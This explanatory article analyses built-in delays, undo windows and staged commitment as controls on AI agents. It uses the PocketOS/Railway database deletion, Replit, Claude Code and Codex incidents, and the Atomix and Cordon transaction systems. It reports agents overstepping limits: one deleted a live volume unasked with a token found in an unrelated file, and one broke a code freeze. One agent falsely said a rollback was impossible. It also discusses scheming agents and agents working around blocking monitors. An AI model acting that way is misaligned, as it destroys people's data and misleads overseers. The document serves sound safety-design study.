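# Built-in delay as a safety control for autonomous AI agents

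## How a built-in delay can prevent an error

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for instance by deleting files or sending payments, with little step-by-step human direction. A built-in delay is time that a designer places between an agent's decision and the moment its effect becomes permanent. The delay is useful because an agent can empty a database in seconds, while the person responsible may be in a meeting or asleep. Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warned in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents can outpace human monitoring, so that mistakes and malicious behaviour pass unnoticed. A delay improves the odds that somebody catches a mistake in time, but it does not make the agent less likely to make one.

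A built-in delay is worth the trouble when it can prevent a catastrophic error, meaning a wrong action that causes very large damage to those affected and that nobody can put right afterwards. An action is wrong if the person in charge would have refused it on seeing it clearly, whether the agent misread an instruction or obeyed an attacker's. If an agent books a meeting for the wrong hour, the error takes a minute to fix. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts that case with an agent that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change becomes hard to reverse once it sets off further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. An agent at the company PocketOS deleted the company's database, a loss that is catastrophic if no usable copy survives.

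### Three forms of delay

A fixed wait (also called mandated latency) is a set period that must pass before an action takes effect. For example, an email program might hold each outgoing message for thirty seconds after the user presses "Send". During that time, the user can press a button, usually labeled "Undo", which stops the message from going out rather than recalling it. If the user does nothing, the program sends the message when the thirty seconds end.

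Staged commitment means holding actions back, or carrying them out in steps, and making them final only when stated conditions are met. For example, software teams routinely keep a programmer's change in a separate copy of the code and merge it into the main version only after automated tests pass and a colleague approves it, which may take minutes or days.

An undo window lets an action take effect at once but allows it to be reversed for a set period, as when a trash folder keeps deleted files for thirty days. Here, "undo" means full reversal, so a refund does not count. It is a second action that compensates for the first without restoring the earlier state exactly. Some actions are irreversible from the start. Once an agent has revealed a secret, deleting the message does not make the reader forget it.

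Several other controls resemble a built-in delay but work differently. The closest is the approval prompt, which requires a person to allow or refuse an agent's action before it runs. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system whose developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system prompts the user before uploading a file but not before scrolling a page. In doubtful cases, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed. After a prompt, the agent waits only until the person answers, which may take half a second. The person must answer, but nothing guarantees that they take time to think. A fixed wait guarantees time for review, though it may pass without anyone looking at the action. The two controls can be combined by making a person's approval one of the conditions in a staged commitment.

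A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period, so errors accumulate more slowly, but the first bad action still takes effect immediately. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a related cap on how many consecutive steps an agent may take autonomously, regardless of how long they take. An off switch affects only what the agent does next. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sensibly includes interruptibility among its ten principles for managing agents, but interrupting an agent doesn't reverse a payment it sent a minute earlier. Slow computation adds time before the decision rather than after it, so a model that reasons for ten minutes and then deletes a table instantly leaves no gap between its decision and the damage.

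### Who proposed it for AI agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) is an early and fairly complete proposal for letting an agent act first and validating the result afterwards. It is based on the observation that people find it much easier to judge the result of code than to check the code before it runs. This approach is acceptable only if the user can reverse the action, so the software keeps earlier states to return to, for example by copying an email before deleting it. Because storing a version for every action takes a lot of resources, the paper suggests grouping actions and saving the state at checkpoints. For actions that cannot be undone, it relies on "damage confinement", which in practice means narrow permissions, such as letting the agent read mail but not send it. In the paper's running example, an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person, which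 cannot be undone.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) extended the idea beyond a single program. They called for "rollback infrastructure", shared mechanisms for voiding or undoing agents' actions, much as banks void fraudulent transactions. Two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent jailbroke the other (manipulated it into dropping its safeguards). Chan and colleagues also expected resistance, for example from merchants, who cannot easily forecast demand when orders may be reversed at unpredictable rates.

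In August 2025, the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature that uses stored snapshots to roll back an agent's changes to files, databases and code. Rubrik's head of AI, Devvret Rishi, warned in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) that bank transfers and anything outside a company's "four walls of control" are harder to undo. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action, but acknowledges the same limit and requires human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems.

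In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies told organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They want a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, and requests to delete logs to be quarantined until a person has reviewed them. IMDA asks for similar checkpoints before permanent deletions, payments and outgoing messages, and recommends refusing an action by default when the human supervisors can't be reached. Nearly all of these measures are forms of staged commitment or undo. The fixed wait is the crudest of the three controls and the easiest to build, but it hardly appears, and the Directorate and its partners specify no waiting period.

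### Notice, decide, stop

A scenario in the agencies' guidance shows what a delay has to accomplish. A company gives an agent permission to install software patches across its machines. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply the security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, erasing the record of who did what.

Suppose the company had imposed a 24-hour wait on log deletions. Within those 24 hours, a person or monitoring program must notice the pending deletion, someone with the authority to stop it must decide to do so, and the cancel command must reach the queue. The time from the wrong decision to when someone or some program notices the pending deletion is the detection time. If the administrators look at the queue once a week, the deletion will very probably still run, a day late, and the company will also have waited a day for every deletion it wanted.

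Reviewers may fail to notice an error during the delay because they have too much to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) considers an incident in which automated monitors raise 5,000 flags while human reviewers can check about 50 records of agent activity a week. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, which is longer than any plausible waiting period, and the agents would keep working throughout.

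Even when the damage is obvious, a person may wrongly decide not to try to undo it. Vanlightly, who writes about software systems, recounts a 2025 case in which an agent deleted a user's database and then told the user that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data, but a more trusting user would have given up on it.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that cancelling an agent's tool call does not remove data the agent has already copied, and that reverting a local file does not retract a published release. Stopping one action also does not stop the agent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* observes that monitors able to block actions generally block them one at a time, so agents can keep searching for workarounds at machine speed.

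If no one catches an error in time, it becomes permanent under a fixed wait or an undo window, whereas under staged commitment the action stays where it is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) relies on this difference when it examines a developer's promise to take down a coding agent after confirming that it is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own aims. Detection and take-down take time, during which the agent's code can reach a product. The paper's answer is to let no code deploy anywhere that matters until it has passed review, so that a slow reviewer delays the work without letting the harm through. This is a good answer, but it depends on the quality of the review, and according to the paper some detections will still come after the code has merged. For those cases, it adds a quarantine that removes everything the agent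 contributed since its last clean baseline.

### A simple model

A little algebra shows how long a delay ought to be. Let r be the probability that an action is a catastrophic error and L the loss it causes. Someone notices errors at a steady rate of λ per hour, so the mean detection time is 1/λ hours, and the chance of noticing within a delay of d hours is 1 − e^(−λd). Once somebody has noticed, the stop succeeds with probability c. The expected loss per action is then

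rL[1 − c(1 − e^(−λd))]

If nobody watches, λ is zero and the bracket equals one, so the loss is rL however long the delay. The chance c limits the share of errors that a delay can prevent. If c is 0.9, a tenth of the errors get through even with an unlimited delay.

Waiting has its own price, k dollars per action per hour, so the full cost is the expression above plus kd. One more hour is worth having as long as the loss it prevents, which is about rLcλe^(−λd), exceeds k. The two balance at the best delay:

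d* = (1/λ) ln(rLcλ/k)

If rLcλ is below k to begin with, the best delay is zero.

In an invented example, one action in 10,000 is a catastrophic error (r = 0.0001) that costs $1 million, so an agent with no delay loses an average of $100 per action. A stop works nine times in ten (c = 0.9), the mean detection time is two hours (λ = 0.5), and waiting costs $1 an hour. The best delay is the natural logarithm of 45 (about 3.8) divided by 0.5, or about 7.6 hours. That delay stops about 88% of the errors. The remaining errors cost about $12 per action and the waiting costs $7.60, for a total of roughly $20 instead of $100.

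The table keeps everything else the same and varies only the detection time.

| Mean detection time | Best delay | Errors stopped | Expected cost per action, waiting included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 41 minutes | 90% | $11 |
| 2 hours | 7.6 hours | 88% | $20 |
| 2 days | 30 hours | 42% | $88 |
| 4 days | none | 0% | $100 |

If an organisation takes two days to notice trouble, the delay grows to 30 hours and saves only $12 per action. If it takes four days, the delay is not worth having. An organisation that is slow to notice trouble therefore cannot make up for it by waiting longer, and past a certain point it should wait less and spend the money on noticing sooner.

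The size of the possible loss matters just as much. With a two-hour detection time and the other numbers unchanged, any action that could lose less than about $22,000 should go ahead without a delay. A blanket delay is therefore hard to defend, and existing practice already sorts actions. IMDA's framework describes Dayos, an enterprise software company whose agent handles internal IT requests. The agent resolves the 60% that are minor and fully reversible, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and it does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer audits a sample of the first group biweekly, which only works if those actions stay reversible for longer than the time between audits.

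The formula may also explain why undo windows tend to run for days while email programs hold messages for seconds. An undo window costs little per hour, because the user already has the benefit of the action and pays mainly for storing the old state. With k at one cent in the two-day case, the best window is about ten and a half days, which stops roughly 90% of errors. The limitation is c, because other people build on what the agent did, and a clean reversal becomes less likely the longer they have had to do so.

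### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a steady detection rate for simplicity. Office staff notice much more on Tuesday morning than on Saturday night, so a 7.6-hour delay that starts on Friday evening may not help. The model also considers each action separately. If a task has twenty steps, each dependent on the one before and each delayed by 7.6 hours, it spends more than six days waiting.

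A delay can also create an error, because an action can go stale while it is held. A purchase that was right at nine o'clock can be wrong by five because the price has moved or a colleague has already bought the item. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a software layer that authorises agents' actions, deals with this by evaluating a held action a second time. A person's approval updates the system's recorded state, but the action must still pass the same test again under the new conditions before it is released. Undoing an action can cause a similar error. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives the example of a shared file, where restoring the saved copy can wipe out work that a colleague has done since.

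A built-in delay can hold up repairs as well as mistakes. If an agent finds a security hole and the patch has to wait 7.6 hours, the hole stays open for that long. Exempting repairs is hard because something has to tell a repair from an attack, and deleting a corrupted table looks much like deleting a healthy one.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that r and λ stay fixed when the delay changes. Chan and colleagues warn that easy rollback creates a moral hazard, giving developers less reason to build good oversight and users less reason to watch their agents. In the invented example, suppose people watch less closely because they know about the delay, and the mean detection time doubles to four hours. The same 7.6-hour delay then stops 77% of errors instead of 88%, and the expected loss from the rest rises from $12 to about $23 per action. Chan and colleagues suggest charging for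 the protection through premiums and deductibles, as insurers do. The agent may also respond to a delay on the tool it usually uses by finding another tool that has none.

Finally, the cost of delay, k, stays at a constant dollar an hour only when nobody else is racing to act first. A trading firm whose agent pauses while a competitor's does not may lose the whole trade. The feared loss is graver in the dispute over de-alerting, which means making reversible changes to nuclear forces so that they take longer to launch. Opponents argue that a country that waits could lose the weapons themselves.

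## The PocketOS deletion and the 48-hour undo window

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. PocketOS wasn't racing a rival, so the case shows fairly clearly what a delay might have done. It also allows a comparison, because Railway, which hosted the database, already gave customers 48 hours to undo this kind of deletion if they requested it by clicking a button, but not if a program requested it.

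Nearly everything known about the case comes from two interested parties, PocketOS founder Jer Crane and Railway. Crane was angry with Railway and had contacted a lawyer by the time the story went public, and Railway had other customers to reassure.

### The founder's account

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for tests. It hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key did not match. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a customer's data.

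To delete a volume through Railway's programming interface (API), a program must send a token, a long string that serves as its password. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned that it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent a single deletion request with the identifier of the volume that held the live customer data. Crane gives the time as nine seconds. It isn't clear exactly what that includes, but nobody could have stepped in.

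The deletion also appeared to have deleted the volume's backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and customers were arriving to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

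Crane also published the agent's reply when asked why it had done this, calling it a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but a language model asked for a reason will produce a plausible one whether or not it had anything to do with the action. The agent's failure to follow its written rules against destructive commands is more telling than its explanation.

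### Railway's account

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, confirms the token, the single request and the immediate deletion, but differs on two points.

The first question is how much power the token had to have. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, and that this one covered the whole account. He conceded that the process for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easy choice. Crane's complaint still stands in one respect, because apart from a scheme for outside apps, none of the kinds Abdelwahab lists restricts a token to one type of operation, such as editing domains.

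The other difference concerns the backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups' records and made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. On Sunday Crane announced that the data were back. Good Morning America (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Cooper restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper confirmed the timing. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

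PocketOS went without its data for about two days, though the repair itself took half an hour. It is unclear why the repair didn't happen on Friday, since Crane also quotes a reply from Cooper to the first alarm. The data came back from backups, most likely the off-site ones. A built-in delay didn't help save the data, because the route the agent used had none.

### The same deletion by two routes

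When a customer deletes a volume in the dashboard and confirms the choice, Railway queues the volume for erasure and emails the customer a link to restore it. The data stay on the disk, and the customer has 48 hours to cancel and get the volume back as it was. After that, Railway erases it. Programmers call this a soft delete. Only the erasure is delayed, but for the customer the delay works as an undo window.

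Until the end of April 2026, the same deletion ran immediately when sent through the API. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts for testing and releasing code had come to rely on authenticated commands running without delay. The reasoning was presumably that a person may click the wrong thing, whereas a script does what its author wrote and tested. An agent sends commands through the API as a script does, but it makes them up as it goes and can misread the situation as badly as a tired employee.

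A customer had already lost data this way on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Two volumes were attached at the same place, which kept the database from starting. The customer deleted one through the API to clear the conflict, but it was the one with the live data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard".

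That customer had also asked for any snapshot from Railway's own infrastructure, and the employee offered none. Less than two weeks later, Railway restored PocketOS's data after exactly the same call. Perhaps the employee did not know about the disaster backups, or the two volumes differed in some way. Either way, customers could hardly rely on a recovery that one of them got and another did not. An emailed restoration link is much better because the customer can use it without persuading anybody.

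### What 48 hours would have done

If the API had given PocketOS the same 48-hour window as the dashboard, that would very probably have been enough time to undo the deletion. Crane noticed the loss, decided to act and raised the alarm, all within ten minutes. Under the model in the previous section, even a one-hour window would catch more than 99% of such errors if ten minutes were the typical detection time. One incident can't establish what is typical, but 48 hours would allow for much slower detection. PocketOS could also have used the undo link without help from Railway's staff, so it might have been down for minutes instead of two days.

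Even a 48-hour undo window can fall mostly on a weekend, as it would have here. PocketOS's car rental customers work on Saturdays and would have complained in time even if Crane had missed the deletion, but a company that sells software to accountants might not have found out until Monday, after the window had closed.

An undo window also protects best when the service loses the volume at once and only the erasure waits. Crane noticed the deletion quickly because the live data had vanished. If the queued volume had stayed connected and kept working until its 48 hours ran out, nothing would have broken on Friday, and the only warning would have been an email, which is easy to overlook. The first visible failure would have come when the data was erased. Disconnecting the volume immediately means a short outage after every mistaken deletion, but this is a reasonable tradeoff because an outage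 is hard to miss.

Crane first demanded a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This would have prevented even the short outage if the owner had read the message before agreeing, but it would also have broken every script that deletes volumes unattended. A soft delete lets those scripts keep working, which may be why Railway could introduce it within days.

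### What Railway changed, and what it missed

In the week after the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that volume deletions through the API now had the same 48-hour window as the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delayed the deletion of backups, so a volume and its backups survive for the same period. He describes the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A Railway employee replying to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* described a narrower fix, saying that the dashboard had had a grace period for some time and that Railway had now updated the one command that lacked it.

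Abdelwahab wrote that "all deletes" now waited 48 hours, but the window appears to have been narrower than that. On 18 June, a customer lost an entire project while clearing out empty duplicates from the command line (whoszsubham, 2026, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). The project contained a live database, and the customer had no backups. Railway's support staff answered that deletions by command line or API were immediate and permanent, and that only the dashboard had a window. The storage team went to look for remnants on the disk.

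Deleting a whole project probably ran code that the April repair had not changed, though Railway's support staff may instead have been repeating old guidance. Later in the summer, a customer who deleted a single volume from the command line did get the 48-hour window, which fits the first explanation. An undo window covers only the commands it has been added to, and a hosting company has many commands that destroy data.

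The window also doesn't replace a separate copy. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of a common database program, still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. It promises only that copies customers export and keep elsewhere will survive the deletion of a volume or project. It advises customers to practise restoring such a copy and to record how long that took and how old the copy was. Crane's was three months old that Saturday.

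### Telling software that a deletion is pending

The new window soon confused a customer who wanted to delete a volume. Around August 2026, the customer moved a database to another region and was left with a stray volume. meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the command-line tool confirmed the deletion and the API returned "true", but the volume was still in the list. The customer tried five approaches, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that service. Railway's automated support replied that the deletion had worked. The volume was in its 48-hour window, and an email with a restoration link had gone out.

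meirelon accepted this and suggested a better message: "queued for deletion — retained for 48h". It would have ended the search at the first attempt instead of the fifth. The customer also pointed out that the dashboard draws each volume on the card of the service it belongs to. A volume without a service has no card, so the owner can neither see nor cancel the pending deletion there and depends entirely on the email.

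The volume held 116 megabytes and cost about two cents a month, so storing it for 48 hours cost roughly a tenth of a cent. The confusion was by far the window's largest drawback.

An agent in the same position could do real harm. Railway had kept the old reply, "true", so that existing scripts would still work, but a program could no longer tell from that reply whether the volume was already gone or would be gone in two days. An agent that receives "true" and then finds the volume still listed has good reason to conclude that the command failed. It may repeat the command, which is harmless, or look for a stronger one. Deleting the whole project is an obvious candidate, and in June project deletion apparently had no undo window.

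The volume also looked healthy, since its recorded state was "READY" and the customer could attach it to a new service. If attaching a volume does not cancel its pending deletion, an agent might store new data on a volume that Railway will erase the next day.

A program can also make the opposite mistake. If it takes "true" to mean the data is already gone, it will record personal data as erased while the data is still on the disk, or tell the owner of a lost database that nothing can be done when an unread email in the inbox contains a link to restore it.

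Better replies to delayed commands would prevent most of this. Each reply should state that the action is pending, when it becomes final and how to cancel it. If the same command arrives again, the reply should be the same, and the delay should still be counted from the first request. The agent's token should not include permission to shorten the delay.

### Other deletions by agents

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale.

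The developer had asked for an updated mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to remove the old one. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the working project and deleted files there. It logged 55,550 deleted files, about 540 a second, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror. The agent itself reported the damage, but only after the script had finished. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, most of the other tasks in the job had gone well, but the project's recorded history could not be recovered. The developer had no current copy elsewhere.

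A fixed wait before the script ran would probably have achieved little, because removing the old mirror was a sensible step and a reviewer would have had to spot the mishandled links in the code. The mistake was plain once the files were gone, so an undo window of an hour would have been ample. The Windows Recycle Bin offers something similar for files that a person deletes by hand in a folder window, but scripts normally bypass it. Railway's customers had run into the same problem, since they could undo deletions made by hand but not those made by a program.

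A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, discovered a deletion later and more by chance. In a forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, the user describes asking Codex to clear unneeded files from a project folder. It began deleting files across the whole drive instead. The user noticed only when error messages appeared about files the agent had no permission to remove, by which time about 700 gigabytes were gone.

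In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the company Replit wiped a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", a declared halt to all changes. This delay existed only as an instruction, which nothing outside the agent enforced. Vanlightly recounts the same deletion, in which the agent wrongly told the user that a rollback was impossible.

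| Case | Loss | Reported speed | Discovery | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | "Seconds", in the agent's words | After the deletion | Data restored by a rollback |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database, and seemingly its backups | 9 seconds | Founder raised the alarm within 10 minutes | Apparently complete, after about two days |
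| Codex, 2026 | About 700 GB | Unknown | During the deletion, from error messages | Doubtful; the user turned to file-recovery software |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | 48,218 files and the project's history | 103 seconds | Agent reported it once the script had ended | History lost, no current copy elsewhere |

In at least three of the four cases, the discovery came too late to stop the damage but early enough to fall within a modest undo window. Getting the data back depended on having a usable copy somewhere the agent's command did not reach.

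### Why these incidents give no error rate

None of this shows how often agents delete things they shouldn't. To calculate an error rate, you need the number of errors and the number of chances to make one, and nobody outside the companies knows the second number. Ten disastrous deletions in a year would be an error rate of one in a thousand if agents had made 10,000 deletions, but one in a million if they had made 10 million.

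The count of errors is no better. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, based on three reports. Such databases depend on somebody writing about a case, and people write about a lost database far more readily than a stray test file. Mistakes that an undo window repaired are probably the most under-reported. A customer who clicks a restoration link ten minutes after a bad deletion has no reason to tell a journalist, so the public record is bound to make delays look less useful than they are.

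Even a comparison of Railway's dashboard and API can't isolate the effect of the dashboard's 48-hour delay, because the dashboard also asks for confirmation and its users are mostly people looking at a screen. If dashboard users lost less data, the delay would explain only part of the difference.

Hosting companies could get much better evidence from records they presumably already keep. They could calculate the share of queued deletions that customers cancel, separately for deletions ordered by people and by programs, as a rough minimum for the rate of mistakes. The time between each deletion and its cancellation would show how quickly customers notice, so a company could work out whether 48 hours is more than enough or too short.

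## Holding an agent's actions until the whole task is settled: the Atomix experiments

An undo window like Railway's deals with one action at a time. But agents mostly do jobs with several steps, where an early step may turn out to be a mistake only because a later one failed. Database engineers addressed this problem decades ago with transactions.

A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes final together or not at all. In a bank transfer, for example, the database has to take $100 from one account and add it to another, and a crash between the two steps would lose the money. The database therefore treats both changes as provisional until the second has gone through, then commits, making both final. If anything fails before then, it aborts and restores the first account's balance. It also prevents simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other, so two withdrawals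 can't both take the same last $100.

A database can do this because it controls all the data. But an agent's tools belong to airlines, shops and mail servers, which act on each request as it arrives. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of software between the agent and its tools that adds the missing commit step. Such software is still rare. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) offered any way to roll back what an agent had done.

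### How Atomix decides that an action is final

A developer first chooses a group of actions that must either all take effect or have none take effect. This group is one transaction, which usually covers one phase of an agent's work rather than a single call or a job lasting days.

Every tool call passes through a small piece of code called an adapter, which records what the call reads, what it may change and whether that change is reversible. Once every call has either returned or been cancelled, Atomix closes this record, and any late addition makes the transaction abort. Atomix then waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive, and only then commits or aborts the transaction.

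The wait matters when several agents share something, such as a hotel reservation. Atomix numbers transactions in order. For each resource r it also keeps a marker, frontier(r). The orchestrator, which is the program that runs the agents, may move this marker up to n only after every transaction numbered below n that touches r has finished. Let R(T) be everything that transaction T read or may change, and e(T) its number (strictly, the highest number among its recorded reads and effects). The commit rule is:

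T may commit only if frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

In words, a transaction becomes final only when nothing numbered earlier can still touch anything it used.

Suppose agent A is changing the dates of a hotel reservation in transaction 5, while agent B is adding breakfast to the same reservation in transaction 7. B finishes first but has to wait, because the marker for the reservation can't go past 5 while A is still working. When A commits, the marker moves to 7 and B satisfies the rule. Atomix then finds that the reservation has changed since B read it, so it aborts B's transaction and schedules a new attempt with the new dates. A transaction about a different hotel doesn't have to wait for A or B.

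A developer can also attach a final check, called a pre-commit hook, that can veto a transaction. Atomix has no built-in rule about whether an action is sensible.

### Booking a trip

In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the reservations go out immediately because the providers allow cancellation and the agent can work with real confirmations. It holds the email at the adapter and reports it to the agent as queued. If every step succeeds, Atomix commits and sends the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email, so the traveller doesn't receive a confirmation for a cancelled trip.

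The email uses staged commitment, while the reservations rely on compensation. The hotel may keep a cancellation fee. It may also have turned away another guest before the cancellation, and cancelling doesn't undo that.

Holding the email works here because no later step depends on it. If the agent had to read a reply before continuing, the developer would have to split the job into two transactions and accept that the first becomes final before the second begins. When a job has two held emails, Atomix sends them in turn, so if the second fails permanently, the first has already gone. Atomix can then only record which email was sent and which wasn't.

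### Recovering from broken tools

The main experiment used the retail part of τ-bench, a standard test in which an agent handles customers' requests at a simulated online shop. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The researchers made each tool call fail with a set probability. Some calls failed before doing anything, some took effect but lost their reply, and others timed out or ran twice. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving behind stray changes, duplicates or failed cancellations.

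The researchers ran 30 tasks per method at each of two fault rates. They built simplified versions of the alternatives rather than testing commercial products.

| Method | Clean success, 10% of calls faulty | Clean success, 30% of calls faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay (restore saved state and run again) | 63% | 53% |
| Try-confirm-cancel (reserve first, confirm later) | 40% | 3% |
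| Compensation only | 37% | 7% |
| Locks with a rollback log | 33% | 3% |
| Atomix without the frontier | 30% | 3% |
| No protection | 27% | 0% |
| Check for changes, then retry | 23% | 7% |

At the higher fault rate, Atomix completed 17 tasks and checkpoint replay completed 16, a difference too small to be statistically meaningful. In a larger comparison at the 10% fault rate, Atomix completed 67 of 114 runs and checkpoint replay completed 61, a gap that chance could easily produce. Checkpoint replay doesn't delay any actions, so the 57% completion rate is poor evidence that holding actions helps. Retrying and cleaning up probably account for most of that rate.

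Success fell from 57% to 3% in the row for Atomix without the frontier. This is odd because these tasks ran mostly one at a time, so there was little earlier work to wait for. The stripped-down version presumably lacked something else as well.

The fault rates are also high. If 30% of calls fail independently, a task with ten calls has about a 3% chance of avoiding a fault. Mohammadi and colleagues say they chose the rates to stress the system rather than to match real services. When they made faults arrive in bursts of three, affecting about 12% of calls, Atomix succeeded in 20 of 30 tasks and the unprotected agent in 18. On WebArena, a test of agents using websites, the alternative of locks with a rollback log still had a 48% success rate at the 30% fault rate, against 57% for Atomix.

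Newer models also need less of this help. Atomix improved most on the other methods when an action took effect but its reply was lost, which can lead an agent to repeat the action. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on such faults after telling them to do everything exactly once. When the agent could look up what had happened, GPT-4.1 still duplicated actions in 83% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none.

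### Keeping an email from going out

The email test is much better evidence for holding actions back. The researchers connected an agent's workflow to a real mail and webhook receiver and made the task go wrong in one of five ways, such as a tool failure, a timeout or a veto from the final check. They ran 100 trials of each, which gave 500 emails that should not go out, and another 500 trials with emails that should be sent.

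Atomix released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones, so its true leak rate is probably below 0.74%. Checkpoint replay had tied with Atomix on the shop tasks, but here it released 200 invalid emails because it repeats calls that have already taken effect. Compensation alone released 400 invalid emails, and an unprotected agent released all 500.

Try-confirm-cancel and locks with a rollback log also scored zero once the researchers had set them up for email. They needed roughly 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, respectively, compared with 17 for Atomix. Writing less code is convenient for a company with dozens of tools, but the protection comes from holding the email, which all three methods do.

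The emails were "invalid" only in the sense that each belonged to a task that had already failed or that Atomix had already been told to abandon. If the agent had addressed an email to the wrong person but the task had otherwise run smoothly, Atomix would have sent it.

The result also depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately gave the email the wrong label, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out. Atomix can hold only actions that pass through its adapters, so an agent that sent a request straight to a service, as the PocketOS agent did, would bypass it.

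### What the waiting costs

Atomix adds very little computing time. It takes 7.7 microseconds per step, compared with 0.8 without transactions, while a typical tool call takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds. In the fault-free τ-bench test, the recorded time was 163.9 seconds with Atomix and 171.2 without it, so the test showed no measurable slowdown.

When four agents competed for the same orders, Mohammadi and colleagues measured no waiting under Atomix and no conflicting changes in 100 runs. Unprotected agents made about five conflicting changes per run. A lock on the whole workflow also prevented these conflicts, but agents waited an average of 112 milliseconds. When a real language model planned between steps, waits under the lock grew to more than 1.5 seconds per run.

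The held email arrives later, by however long the rest of the transaction takes. The delay does little to slow the agent, which keeps working in the meantime. But the hold ends when the transaction does, so people have little time to notice anything. If Atomix had held the PocketOS deletion as a transaction of its own, it would have released it almost at once, because the request was valid and presumably no earlier work was pending.

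### Checking the whole task before release

In a separate test, Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 transactions with invalid content, and it committed all of them. With a pre-commit hook attached it committed none, but the user has to write the hook. The test therefore shows that Atomix enforces a good rule when given one, but doesn't address how to produce that rule.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) centres its design on that check. The system applies an agent's file changes to a shadow copy, keeps outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which results the agent derived from which others. Before releasing anything, it checks the whole set against a policy, then either makes everything final or discards it all.

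For example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain an API key, summarises them, and prepares a message for the on-call team. Each step looks normal, so a person who approves one tool call at a time could easily allow them all. The danger is visible only when someone traces the key from the logs through the summary to the message.

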